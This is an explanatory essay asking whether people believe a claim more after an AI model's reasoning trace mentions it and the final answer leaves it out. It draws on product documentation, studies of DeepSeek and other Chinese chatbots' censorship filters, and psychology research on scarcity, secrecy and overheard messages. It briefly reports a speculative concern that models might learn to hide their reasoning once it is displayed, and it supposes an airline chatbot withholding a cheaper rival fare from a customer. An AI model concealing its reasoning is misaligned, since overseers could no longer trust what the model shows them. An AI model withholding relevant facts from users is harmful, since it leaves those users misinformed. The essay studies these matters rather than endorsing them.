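# Do people believe a claim more after seeing an AI model leave it out of its answer?

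## Reasoning traces and the claims that answers leave out

A reasoning model is a language model (a program that generates text) that writes out its working before it replies. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek all offer models of this kind. The working often contains claims that the reply leaves out, and in many products users can open some version of the working and read them. No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether people believe a claim more after seeing it left out in this way.

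According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, the model restates the question, tries one approach and then another, checks intermediate results and abandons the lines that fail, then draws on this work to write its reply. The reasoning can be much longer than the reply. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Reasoning models*, explains that it may run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one). In the guide's sample usage record, the model produced 1,186 tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning and 162 were the reply.

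The *reasoning trace* is the text a model writes while working towards an answer, where the user can see it. A *reasoning summary* is a shortened or rewritten version that the company displays in place of the trace. The *final answer* is the text that the model presents as its reply. A *dropped claim* is a claim that the user saw in a trace, a summary or a partial reply but that is absent from the final answer. Summaries are included because most products now show only those. Claims that the model rejects out of the user's sight are excluded because they can't change what the user believes.

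### What users can see in late 2026

Mostly summaries, and often only on request.

Anthropic does not release Claude's raw reasoning under any setting. A different model summarizes it, and on current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, developers receive the summary only if they ask for it. In the Claude app, the summary appears in an expandable "Thinking" section above the reply, according to *Using extended thinking*, an Anthropic help page from the period of the Claude 4 models. Anthropic had earlier let users see the thought process of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it called this a research preview and promised only to weigh the pros and cons for later models. One of its concerns, which it called speculative, was that models might learn in training that their thoughts would be displayed and start to hide some of them.

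OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning, but developers can opt in to receive a summary. ChatGPT users see a "Thinking trace" without opting in. According to *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page from June 2026, the trace appears whenever the user selects Thinking mode manually, but it may not appear when the system switches to that mode automatically and the reasoning is brief. Despite its name, the trace is presumably a summary too.

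GPT-6 has since made the working harder to separate from the reply, because it can begin answering while it is still thinking and add findings as it goes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* date this change to 7 October 2026, and its December help page, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, still lists the feature for every thinking level except Pro. A user can now read the start of an answer before the model has finished checking it, so the reply itself could contain a claim that later text contradicts.

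Coding tools sometimes show less of a model's reasoning. In *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that Codex, the company's coding agent, gave only the headings of its reasoning summaries after a change on 9 July 2026. The headings for a puzzle about twelve coins included "Establishing generic labeling and weighing framework", which contains no claim that an answer could leave out. OpenAI's paid developer interface still returned whole paragraphs for the same puzzle.

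Google supplies "thought summaries", which its *Gemini thinking* defines as summarized versions of the model's raw thoughts. Developers can view the full thinking process in a tool called Agent Studio, according to Google's *Thinking*. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reports that when developers protested at the switch to summaries, Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, replied that the percentage of people who read the thoughts in the Gemini app "is very small". If he is right, any effect of seeing a claim left out of an answer can reach only a small share of that app's users.

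Raw traces are still available mainly in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Chinese company DeepSeek released one, R1, in January 2025 and let users read its raw trace. OpenAI also has open-weight models, called gpt-oss. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* recommends that companies hosting these models return the raw reasoning with the answer unless the developer excludes it.

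Summaries of a model's reasoning can also leave claims out. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*, R1's openness seems to have pushed OpenAI to show more of o3-mini's reasoning, but users got a processed version. A company representative said that an extra step simplified the explanations, removed any "unsafe" ones and translated the result into the user's language. Readers never see a claim removed at this step, so they can't notice that the answer leaves it out. In Anthropic's app, when safety systems flag something in the reasoning, the display can stop partway with a message that the rest is not available, so readers know something is missing but not what it is.

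### Four ways to drop a claim

Models most commonly leave a claim out of an answer because they checked it and found it false. For example, a model asked when the Eiffel Tower opened might start with 1887 in its reasoning trace, note that construction began that year, and settle on 1889. Its answer then rightly gives only 1889.

Other claims are left out because they are true but unnecessary, or too uncertain to include. In an example from OpenAI's guide, the question is the capital of France. The reasoning summary mentions the history, art and culture of Paris and the idea of adding "just a hint of that charm", but ends with a decision to answer directly, without the fluff. The answer is a single sentence naming the city. A model asked who founded a small local firm, by contrast, may produce a surname in its trace, fail to confirm it, and reply that it does not know.

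A model can also leave out a claim because of a rule, either in a business's instructions or learned in training, to avoid a subject. Suppose an airline tells its chatbot not to discuss competitors. In its reasoning trace, the chatbot notes that a rival flies the same route for less, but its answer lists only the airline's own flights. It leaves out the rival's lower fare even though nobody doubted the claim and it was directly relevant to the question.

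The last possibility is that a separate program erases text after the user has seen it. The model's reply appears on the screen, a filter detects something forbidden in it, and the interface replaces the reply with a stock message. DeepSeek's app did this to answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre.

A correction, a trim and a rule look alike to the user because each leaves a sentence in the trace that is missing from the answer. Sometimes the trace gives the reason, as it does for Paris, but a summary of the trace may omit it and a hurried reader will skip it. Erasure by a filter is much more conspicuous because the user watches it happen. It is probably the rarest of the four causes in everyday use and the most likely to make people suspect that the missing claim was true. How justified that suspicion is depends a good deal on which cause removed the claim.

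### DeepSeek's vanishing answers

By late January 2025, DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store, and many new users quickly noticed Chinese censorship, which they had never encountered before. *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot* (Meyer, 2025) reported that when somebody asked R1 about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, the app started to type out information about the killing of protesters there in 1989. It then deleted the answer and replaced it with "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." A question about the Uyghurs, a Muslim minority in China's Xinjiang region, produced paragraphs on human rights violations, followed by the same message.

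A few days later, Li (2025) tried a longer list of questions in English and Chinese for the German broadcaster DW, in *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?* The English replies were detailed, but several were soon deleted. A 662-word analysis of whether Taiwan is a sovereign state disappeared seconds after the chatbot finished it. A 677-word reply on the camps in Xinjiang, with phrases such as "mass detention" and "forced assimilation", and an 800-word history of Tibet each lasted two seconds. In Chinese, the chatbot mostly refused or gave the official position, for instance that the camps were vocational training centres, so there was usually nothing to delete. When asked about Tiananmen in either language, it began a response and stopped at once.

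Two seconds is too short to read 677 words, but the text had been appearing on the screen as the model wrote it, so an attentive user would have had longer to read the opening paragraphs. A phrase like "mass detention" can also be read at a glance. Li advised people using the chatbot in English to save their answers quickly.

Meyer also reported on a distillation of R1, a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained to reproduce some of R1's knowledge. It ran on a laptop, away from DeepSeek's servers, and answered questions about Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. This suggests that the hosted service filters answers. Training may also play a part, since the laptop version declined to discuss whether Xi Jinping had done anything bad but answered the same question about Donald Trump.

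### An audit of 646 prompts

In a less obvious kind of loss, the trace remains but the answer is about something else. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, tried to measure how often this happens. They took 646 topics, each with at least one suppressed article, from the archive of China Digital Times, an organisation that preserves material removed by Chinese censors. In February and March 2025 they sent every topic to R1 through DeepSeek's developer interface, asking in Mandarin for a comment on "this social issue in China". Their baseline was 20 topics unrelated to China, including the death of Queen Elizabeth II, the Suez Canal blockage and Florida Man.

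The interface returns the trace and the answer as separate pieces of text, which makes comparison easy. For each topic the researchers counted the prompt's keywords in both and worked out a relevance score:

relevance score = (topic keywords in the answer ÷ topic keywords in the trace) × 100

A score of 0 means that the trace mentioned the topic and the answer contained none of its keywords.

Outright refusal was rare. Of the 646 sensitive prompts, 12 (1.9%) produced an error message or a blank. Another 72 (11.1%) scored 0, meaning that the trace addressed the topic but the answer did not. None of the baseline prompts scored 0. The median score was also lower for sensitive topics than for the baseline, and the difference was statistically significant for prompts about both particular events and general issues.

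The losses were greatest for prompts about legal institutions, politics and ideology, and historical events. About a quarter of the historical prompts triggered some form of censorship, while prompts about science and technology or about environment and rural issues triggered none. Qiu and colleagues found that the off-topic answers mostly followed prompts that criticised the Chinese government or its leaders, or that called for collective action.

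A keyword count is blunt, so the researchers added a second comparison. They fed each trace to DeepSeek-V3, the base model on which DeepSeek built R1, and treated the output as the answer that the trace should have led to. Then they compared this "expected" answer with the one R1 had really given, on a scale of shared vocabulary from 0 to 1. Eleven of the twelve subject groups had a median above 0.50, though in most groups at least one answer fell below 0.40. (The weighting formula in the paper would give zero weight to any word that occurs in only one of the two texts, which can't be what they intended. Presumably the software used a variant.)

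They also listed words in the expected answers that were missing from R1's. For prompts about events, "policy" was missing 68 times, "fact" 58 times and "transparency" 52 times. For prompts about general issues, "people" was missing 69 times, "government" 66 and "leader" 65. R1's answers on general issues more often used words such as "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

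This second comparison may be unreliable. The word missing most often in both sets was "review" or "comment", followed closely by "dimension" and "objective". "Suggestion" and "improve" also ranked high for events. People use these words when they assess a piece of writing. V3's whole prompt was a long piece of reasoning, and it may often have assessed that reasoning instead of completing it. If so, many of the "missing" words were never candidates for R1's answer, and their absence has nothing to do with censorship.

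The figure of 72 is more reliable because it does not depend on V3. But it measures the loss of a topic, not of a particular claim, and an answer could keep a claim while rewording every keyword. It also does not distinguish trained avoidance from a hidden filter. Qiu and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's technical report does not make clear whether any safety filter sits between the trace and the answer. They also note that Naseh and colleagues found a much higher rate of censorship in distilled versions of R1 on similar topics, which suggests that training alone can cause much of this avoidance.

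### Where five Chinese services block text

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues studied the filters rather than the models in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a paper for the February 2026 NDSS security symposium. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they drew up 80 sensitive questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. In March 2025 they asked five chat services all 240 versions, five times each.

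They found blocking at three stages: when the question arrives, around the web search that some answers rely on, and while the model is writing its reply. If the question is blocked, the user sees only a refusal. Only a block on the reply can create a dropped claim. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen sometimes showed the reply briefly before replacing it with an error message. DeepSeek did 62.2% of its blocking at this stage, and its blocked replies were, on average, nearly as long as its normal ones.

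| Service (company) | Question versions blocked at least once, of 240 | What a block on the reply looked like |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat (Baidu) | 186 | Most of the reply cut off, sometimes after a word or two |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | 117 | Reply sometimes visible briefly, then an error message |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | 88 | Reply sometimes visible briefly, then an error message |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 62 | Reply sometimes visible briefly, then a content warning |
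| Doubao (ByteDance) | 14 | Reply breaks off and gives way to an ordinary-looking refusal |

In four of the five services, any question that was blocked once was blocked on all five attempts. Blocks on replies were much less consistent. Of the 349 cases in which a service blocked the reply to a version of a question at least once, only 29 recurred on every attempt. This makes sense because the filter reacts to what the model writes, which changes each time. A user whose answer disappeared might well have been able to keep one by asking again.

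The filters sometimes removed even widely known facts. When asked who the leader of China is, Qwen generated a reply naming Xi Jinping, but the filter replaced it with a warning that the text might contain inappropriate content. In other cases, Qwen and Baidu-Chat left a sensitive reply on the screen and only added a notice.

The DeepSeek test used V3 with web search, not R1, so the text that appeared and then vanished was a reply, not a reasoning trace. Ablove and colleagues also describe their results as a snapshot, and all five services have changed since. Still, the basic experience is clear. Somebody asks about the camps in Xinjiang, glimpses the words "mass detention", and then sees an invitation to talk about something else. When the text disappears, they have learned something about the chatbot but nothing more about Xinjiang. The question is whether they now believe the claim more.

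## What it means to believe a withheld claim more

To believe a withheld claim more is to become more confident that it is true. The airline's chatbot noted in its reasoning trace that a rival flies the same route for less, but its answer never mentioned the rival. A customer who notices the omission might look up the rival's fares, decide that airlines ought to publish each other's prices, stop trusting the chatbot, or post a screenshot, all without becoming more confident that the rival is cheaper. Researchers have often measured something other than this confidence.

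*Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person can believe something without actively thinking about it, so the customer may leave the chat slightly surer about the fare without having considered it.

Experimenters usually measure belief by degree, asking people for a number. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, asked people to rate how true a claim was from 0 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). They also asked how much people agreed with statements that were related to the claim but didn't repeat it, such as one about Facebook spending money to promote inoffensive language. Indirect questions like these can detect a belief that someone reasons from but has never put into words.

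### Curiosity, attitude, trust and sharing

Library loans measure curiosity about a book. Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues (2025) found in *Book Bans in American Libraries* that loans of frequently banned titles rose by 12% after bans, compared with similar unbanned books. The rise was 11.2% even in states without bans. The gains came entirely from less famous authors, which suggests that the bans worked partly as advertising. But a loan does not show whether the borrower thought the book was right, and for a novel the question hardly makes sense. Curiosity can even lower belief, since someone who checks a claim that an AI left out may find that it is false.

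Worchel, Arnold and Baker (1975), in *The Effects of Censorship on Attitude Change*, measured students' agreement with a censored position. They told the students they could not hear a taped speech because an outside group had objected to it. The speech supposedly argued either that police should never be allowed on university campuses or that mixed dormitories benefit university life. The students rated how much they wanted to hear the tape and, in what looked like a separate survey, how much they agreed with its position.

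"Police should never be allowed on campus" isn't true or false in the way that a claim about a fare or a date is, although the statement about dormitories comes closer. The students also never heard the speech, so no particular claim in it could become more credible to them. They were like users who are told that a reasoning trace exists but aren't allowed to see it.

Trust is about the source, and AI researchers' measures of it don't always agree. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants rated the statement "I trust the AI system's outputs" on a seven-point scale. They also judged whether each of eight answers to science and mathematics problems was correct, earning 25 cents for each correct judgement. Those judgements are much closer to belief than the rating is. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*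 (2025), "trust" meant agreeing with the AI in a final decision. Agreement rose from 88.7% when no reasoning was shown to 90.7% with extensive reasoning.

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that marks unsupported claims in an AI model's answer and shows which claims from the source papers the answer leaves out. The 26 researchers who tried it reported trusting the model less than when they used ordinary citations, but they relied on the model's text just as heavily when editing it.

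Trust in the model is an especially poor measure of belief in a dropped claim because trust can raise or lower that belief. A customer who trusts the model may assume it had a good reason to leave out the rival's fare, and so believe the claim less. A customer who distrusts the model may suspect a cover-up and believe the claim more, or may dismiss both the trace and the answer because they come from the same model.

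Willingness to share a claim is an even weaker sign of belief, since people may share a screenshot of a vanishing answer because it is entertaining, whether or not the answer was right. In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, one randomly assigned group judged whether headlines were accurate, while another said whether they would consider sharing the same stories online. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* reviews experiments of this kind and reports that people are often good at telling true headlines from false ones, but that truth has very little effect on what they say they would share. Political loyalty is a better predictor of sharing. Belief and sharing are still somewhat related. In *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation*, Chinese readers were less willing to share debunked claims that they had correctly classified as false, although answering both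 questions in sequence may have made them more attentive to accuracy.

### More than what?

Believing a withheld claim "more" means believing it more than in some other situation, and several situations could serve as the comparison. In this example, which uses invented numbers, four separate groups of readers rate how likely a claim is to be true, from 0 to 100.

| Condition | What the reader has seen | Average belief (invented) |
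|---|---|---|
| A | Never saw the claim | 30 |
| B | The claim in the trace and again in the answer | 55 |
| C | The claim in the trace, then an answer without it | 40 |
| D | The claim in the trace, with no answer yet | 42 |

Three differences matter:

exposure effect = D − A = 42 − 30 = +12

withdrawal effect = C − D = 40 − 42 = −2

total effect = C − A = 40 − 30 = +10

The total effect is always the sum of the other two. Here, reading the claim in the trace raised belief in it by 12 points, and seeing the model leave it out of the answer lowered belief by 2. Readers therefore believe the claim 10 points more than if they had never seen it, even though the omission itself made them believe it less.

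Omission accounts for only 2 points of the 15-point drop from B to C. The other 13 are the gap between B and D, which is the boost a claim gets when readers see it a second time and the model endorses it. An experimenter who ran only B and C could not separate the two effects and might conclude that omission ruins a claim's credibility. One who ran only A and C would see a 10-point gain and might well attribute it to the appeal of forbidden information.

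The signs can also be reversed. Suppose that a trace mentions a claim mainly to cast doubt on it, so belief falls from 30 to 20, and that belief then rises to 26 because the omission makes readers suspicious. The withdrawal effect is +6, although the total effect is −4. Separating the two effects requires at least three groups. Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues (2016) used such a design in *Classified or Coverup?* to distinguish the effect of redactions from the effect of the documents that contained them.

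Ecker and colleagues came closest to this design, using claims presented as social-media posts. One group never saw the claims, a second only read them, and a third read them and then saw fact-checks that marked the false ones "FALSE" with a red cross. A week later, average belief in the false claims was 4.38 out of 10 in the first group, 4.81 in the second and 3.86 in the third. If these stand for A, D and C, the exposure effect was +0.43, the withdrawal effect −0.95 and the total effect −0.52. After the researchers corrected for multiple tests, only the withdrawal effect was statistically significant, though the exposure effect a week after reading was significant in a larger second experiment.

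A "FALSE" label gives readers a verdict that they would have to guess from a silent omission. So the −0.95 figure presumably overstates how much a silent omission would reduce belief, and it doesn't rule out an increase.

The size of the effect also depends on when belief is measured. In the second experiment, when both groups answered after a one-minute puzzle, the group that saw the fact-checks scored 1.73 points lower on the indirect questions than the group that saw only the claims. After a week, the gap was 0.53 points. A withdrawal effect measured immediately may therefore poorly predict what people believe later.

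### Why the comparison is hard to make

Condition A is difficult to arrange because asking people directly how much they believe a claim also shows them the claim. This is one reason Ecker and colleagues put their indirect questions first. In *Do Survey Questions Spread Conspiracy Beliefs?*, a standard question about a conspiracy theory made people more likely to endorse the theory a week later, but a question that also offered an innocent explanation did not.

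Asking the same readers to rate the claim after the trace and again after the answer would therefore be risky. The first question would itself repeat the claim, and some of the resulting belief could be mistaken for an effect of the withdrawal. Using separate groups avoids this. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* took both approaches, comparing people with their own earlier answers and with a group that saw no correction. It also used several questions for each outcome, because single questions are often unreliable and can produce apparent backfire effects.

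Another difficulty is that the rest of the answer can also change how much readers believe the withheld claim. When a model considers 1887 as the opening date of the Eiffel Tower and then answers 1889, readers will believe 1887 less because the answer contradicts it, whether or not they notice that the model left it out. C minus D would include this change in the withdrawal effect. An experiment with all four conditions would need claims that the rest of the answer neither supports nor contradicts.

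### Who should care about which effect

Strictly, whether people believe a claim more because a model left it out depends only on the withdrawal effect. If that effect is zero or negative, the omission does not increase belief, however large the total effect is.

A designer who is deciding whether to show traces has more reason to care about the total effect. If users see a false claim in a trace and end up 10 points more confident in it, they are worse informed, even if the omission itself did no harm. If the claim is true, as with the rival airline's fare, the same increase leaves them better informed. But once the designer has decided to show traces, users have already seen the claim by the time the answer appears. The answer can then affect only what happens after D, for example by explaining why it leaves the claim out.

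### Readers who never notice

Readers can react to an omission only if they notice it. They have to open the trace, read the claim, read the answer and remember enough of the trace to notice that the claim is missing.

Many users won't notice a withheld claim in a model's thoughts. Kilpatrick's remark about the Gemini app suggests that few of its users read the thoughts at all. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) tested an interface for inspecting and steering a model's reasoning, and one participant who had read a lot of that reasoning said "it might not be practical to do so in every case". The thoughts may also be shown only briefly. In the *Watching AI Think* (2026) experiment, the chatbot's thinking appeared for five seconds before its reply.

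Even attentive readers can misread a model's reasoning trace. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked people which steps in a trace had influenced later ones. They were right 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. Readers who are this poor at judging how the steps connect may notice that a claim is missing and still be wrong about why the model left it out.

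Research on disclosure supports the same conclusion. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a game in which a sender could withhold unfavourable information from a receiver. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback. According to Harvard Business Review's *Missing Product Information Doesn't Bother Consumers as Much as It Should*, people who notice that a seller has withheld something may not suspect a motive unless something strongly flags it.

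In both cases, though, people had never seen the missing information. A reader who has just read a claim should find its absence easier to spot, and DeepSeek's vanishing paragraphs were hard to miss. But most readers probably don't notice when a model drops one sentence from a long trace.

If only readers who notice an omission change their beliefs, the effect is hard to detect in an experiment. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of readers notice and believe the claim 20 points more, while the rest don't change. The average withdrawal effect is then 0.1 × 20 = 2 points, which a study of ordinary size could easily miss. Comparing readers who noticed with those who didn't wouldn't isolate the effect, because attentive readers differ in other ways too. Researchers could point out the omission to a random half of readers, which would measure the effect of noticing but not how often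 readers notice in ordinary use.

Several explanations for a positive withdrawal effect work only if readers notice that a claim has been removed. People may value the claim more because it has become hard to get. They may want to reassert a freedom that somebody has threatened, which psychologists call reactance, or they may reason that nobody would remove a claim unless it were true. Secrecy depends only partly on noticing the removal, because a trace can feel like a look behind the scenes even when the answer repeats every word of it. Any credibility that a claim gains that way is part of the exposure effect.

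People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, and they may do so without noticing the repetition or remembering where they saw it. But this too is part of the exposure effect, and leaving the claim out of the answer means that readers see it one time fewer. Claims can also keep influencing people's judgement after a correction. A reader who overlooks the omission has received no correction, so the claim stays in memory with whatever credibility the trace gave it.

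## Messages that seem scarce, secret or overheard

Reading a model's reasoning trace can feel like reading somebody's private notes. Before chatbots existed, psychologists found that people sometimes think better of information when it is hard to get, when it used to be secret, or when the speaker seems unaware of an audience. Whether these effects apply to a claim that appears in the trace but not in the answer depends on how closely a trace resembles a secret or an overheard remark.

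### Scarcity

In *Implications of Commodity Theory for Value Change*, Brock (1968) proposed that people value a commodity more when it is harder to get. Brock defined a commodity as anything useful that a person can possess and pass on to somebody else, which includes messages. The theory therefore predicts that information will gain value if few people have it, if getting it takes money or effort, or if somebody restricts or delays it.

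*Effects of supply and demand on ratings of object value* (Worchel, Lee and Adewole, 1975) reports the best-known experiment in this tradition. People rated scarce cookies as more desirable than plentiful ones. They also valued cookies more when a plentiful supply had run short than when there had been few all along, and more when the shortage came from high demand than from an accident.

The case in which cookies ran short is the closest match to an AI model leaving out a claim, because the reader saw the claim before finding it missing from the answer. However, leaving out a claim doesn't take it away from someone who has already read it, whereas a cookie is gone once somebody else eats it. A customer who read that a rival airline flies the route for less still knows this after the airline's chatbot leaves it out.

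In *Influence*, Robert Cialdini retells the cookie experiment and adds that people wanted the scarce cookies more but did not think they tasted any better. Scarcity can likewise make people value a claim more, meaning that they want to have it, keep it or pass it on, without making them believe it more. For example, a journalist might pay well for a leaked memo while suspecting that it is forged.

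The large body of research on scarcity offers limited evidence about belief, because the studies described here measure how much people want products, not whether they believe a statement. *Scarcity Effects on Value* (Lynn, 1991) pooled the experiments on commodity theory in a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies). Scarcity raised value on average, but by significantly different amounts in different studies. *Scarcity tactics in marketing*, a newer meta-analysis of 416 effect sizes, found that some scarcity tactics work better than others. *The effects of scarcity appeal on product evaluation* (Lee, Oh and Jung, 2014) suggested that results vary partly because shoppers who take a shortage as a sign of quality will like the product more, while those who see it as a sales tactic will be less impressed.

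Scarcity might still affect belief indirectly, by making people think harder. Brannon and Brock (2001), as summarised by Haseler-Young (2014), found that people reacted more extremely to a persuasive message when it came with a claim of scarcity. This effect disappeared when people were given something else to think about, which suggests that it depended on careful thought. If so, scarcity should make strong claims more persuasive and weak ones less so. For example, a reader who thinks hard about why a model wrote 1887 as the Eiffel Tower's opening date and then dropped it may well realise that the tower could not have opened in the year its construction began.

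### The secrecy heuristic

In *The Secrecy Heuristic*, Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) argued that people use secrecy as a rule of thumb for judging the quality of information, and tested this in three experiments on American foreign policy. Quality includes accuracy, so this research is more relevant to belief than the work on cookies.

In the opening experiment of *how secrecy can distort data* (2013), 97 Americans from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, played advisers at the State Department. They were told one good thing and one bad thing about each of four foreign politicians and had to say whether the United States should support each one. One politician, for example, had handled a border dispute well but appeared to be a crook. Some participants read that the bad news was secret and the good news public, and others read the reverse. On a scale from 1 to 5,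 average support was 2.53 when the bad news was secret and 3.01 when the good news was secret.

The gap of 0.48 points means that participants gave more weight to secret information, but it doesn't show why. They may have thought a secret item was more likely to be true, or more important.

In the next experiment, 56 students at the University of Colorado Boulder were asked directly about quality. They read two real policy papers from 1995 about whether the United States should stop Belarus from selling fighter jets to Peru. The State Department's paper supported intervention and the National Security Council's opposed it, according to *Want your report to be read and believed?* (Roggeveen, 2013). For each student, one of the two papers, chosen at random, carried a stamp showing that it had once been secret.

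The council's paper scored 8 out of 11 for quality among students who thought it had been secret, and 6.89 among those who thought it had always been public. Across both papers, Richey (2013), in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*, gives averages of 7.46 for secret and 6.93 for public, a statistically significant difference. If the two groups of students were the same size, these figures also imply the scores for the State Department's paper:

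secret: 2 × 7.46 − 8 = 6.92

public: 2 × 6.93 − 6.89 = 6.97

| Paper | Score as a secret paper | Score as a public paper | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Council | 8.00 | 6.89 | +1.11 |
| State Department (implied) | 6.92 | 6.97 | −0.05 |
| Both | 7.46 | 6.93 | +0.53 |

So the stamp does not seem to have helped the State Department's paper. With so few students, this could be chance, but the effect may also depend on who kept the secret. People may expect the National Security Council to have better secrets than the State Department.

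The last of the three experiments used another council document, a 1978 memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (2013) quotes the researchers' account of it. Some people read that the memo had been secret and only for the council's use until its recent release, while others read that it had always been public. Those who thought it had been secret found it more useful, important and accurate, and judged the council's decisions based on it to be wiser. Richey reports a correlation of 0.41 between people's ratings of the information and of the decision, with a p-value of 0.003. An ordinary two-sided test would give that p-value with about 50 participants, so this experiment was presumably small too.

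Nobody appears to have published a direct replication. Petréa Mitchell, who had read the full paper, noted in a comment on *Secret Information Is More Trusted* that the researchers deliberately chose obscure topics because they assumed people would already have opinions about familiar ones. The heuristic may therefore matter mainly when readers have little other basis for judging a claim, though that would still include a lot of what people ask chatbots.

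### Is it a mistake to trust secrets?

Richey lists three reasons Travers and colleagues gave for why people might use this rule of thumb. Secret information is sometimes better, as with a stock tip that nobody else has. People's own secrets tend to be things that others would like to know. And governments act as if secrets are valuable, spending heavily to keep their own and to find out other countries'.

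The researchers said in The New York Times that people had inflated the value of information simply because it was secret. Dick Heuer, commenting on Richey's post, objected that nobody had shown secret reports to be less accurate than newspaper reports on the same events. If secret reports are usually more accurate, preferring them is sensible. Another commenter replied that preferring secret reports works only as long as they tend to be more reliable, and that it will fail if officials classify too much.

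An official usually has to decide that a document is worth protecting before making it secret, whereas a model often drops a claim because it has checked the claim and found it false. A reader who gave claims left in a reasoning trace the same extra trust as secret government files would therefore often be trusting claims the model had rejected.

### Disliking secrecy while trusting secrets

Research on public attitudes to secrecy might seem to contradict Travers and colleagues. *Why So Secretive?* (Myrick, 2020) reports three survey experiments, each with 1,000 American adults, on whether people object when their government acts in secret. In one scenario, the United States decides to help rebels overthrow a dictator who tortures his people. The government either informs the public or keeps the operation completely secret, depending on the version. Participants rated their approval from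 1 to 7, then learned whether the operation had succeeded and rated it again.

Myrick also tried to make the secrecy look worse. In some versions more than 80% of the public opposed interfering, and in others military experts agreed that secrecy would make no difference to the outcome. Even so, people only weakly preferred openness and cared far more about whether the operation worked. Myrick's later study, *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, found that people generally disliked secret talks but accepted them more readily when the talks involved sensitive information than when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home.

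Participants said whether they approved of what a government did, not whether they believed a document it had hidden. A person can dislike official secrecy and still think that secret files are more accurate than press releases. Stephen Morley, another commenter on *Secret Information Is More Trusted*, held this view. He argued that a once-secret document deserves more trust because documents written for the public go through PR management, but that this is no reason to support mass surveillance.

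*Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) studies officials who speak about secret operations without giving their names, a case between secrecy and openness. In two survey experiments with nationally representative samples, these anonymous messages raised support for covert action more than messages from named sources did, apparently because people inferred that the policy was succeeding. This is at least partly a change in belief about facts. But the officials chose to speak and their messages reached the public as intended, so people were responding to a hint of inside knowledge rather than to the removal of information.

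### Overheard remarks

Morley trusted secret documents because their authors weren't writing for the public. The same reasoning applies to overheard conversations, and researchers studying those did measure belief in a factual claim.

Walster and Festinger (1962), in *The Effectiveness of "Overheard" Persuasive Communications*, took students on a tour that included an observation room, where they heard a recording of two graduate students talking, presented as a live conversation. The speakers played down the link between smoking and cancer and said smoking might even do people good because it relieves tension. Some visitors thought the speakers knew they were listening, and others thought they were eavesdropping.

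A week later, a different experimenter gave the students a questionnaire in one of their regular classes. It seemed to come from the National Institutes of Health, and four of its questions were about whether smoking causes cancer. The students who thought they had been eavesdropping had moved further towards the speakers' view than those who thought the speakers were aware of them.

This is better evidence about belief than anything in the research on scarcity. The questions concerned a matter of fact, the students had no obvious reason to connect the survey with the tour, and the difference was still there after a week. The claim was also false, so overhearing it misinformed people. The usual explanation is that listeners discount a claim when the speaker may be trying to persuade them, and a speaker who doesn't know they are there can't be trying to do that.

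In *Ineffectiveness of "Overheard" Counterpropaganda*, Brock and Becker (1965) found that overhearing a message made it more persuasive only when the message was welcome and the subject mattered to the listeners. Students who smoked, for example, would have been glad to hear that smoking was harmless. In the airline example, a customer hoping for a cheap ticket would be glad to learn of a cheaper rival, but someone who had just paid for a non-refundable seat would not. If overhearing makes claims more believable, it should do so mainly for claims that readers would like to be true.

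### Does a dropped claim look like an overheard one?

These findings suggest an argument about traces:

1. People give more credit to a message that does not seem to be for them.
2. A claim that a model writes in its trace and leaves out of its answer looks like such a message.
3. So people will give more credit to a claim when the model leaves it out.

The studies of secrecy and overhearing give some support to the opening premise, at least for messages people welcome and topics they don't know well. It is much more doubtful that a claim an AI model leaves out of its answer resembles an overheard one.

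A trace that every user can open is neither scarce nor secret. Most products show a summary meant for users, so reading it is not much like overhearing a conversation.

There are exceptions. OpenAI and Anthropic do keep their models' raw reasoning secret, so a leaked passage of it would have much in common with a declassified memo, and readers might give it extra credit for that reason. DeepSeek's vanishing answers also become scarce in a real sense, since a user who did not save the text cannot scroll back to it. Even then, only that copy of the text is scarce. Outside China, a user who glimpsed "mass detention" can find plenty about the camps in Xinjiang with an ordinary search. For someone behind China's internet controls the information itself is hard to get, and commodity theory would apply more fully. (A user who resents the deletion may also feel reactance, which is a separate mechanism.)

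Another problem is that a reader "overhears" everything in the trace, including the claims that the answer repeats. If readers believe a claim more because the trace seems candid, that increase is therefore part of the exposure effect (from seeing the claim in the trace), not the withdrawal effect (from seeing the answer leave it out).

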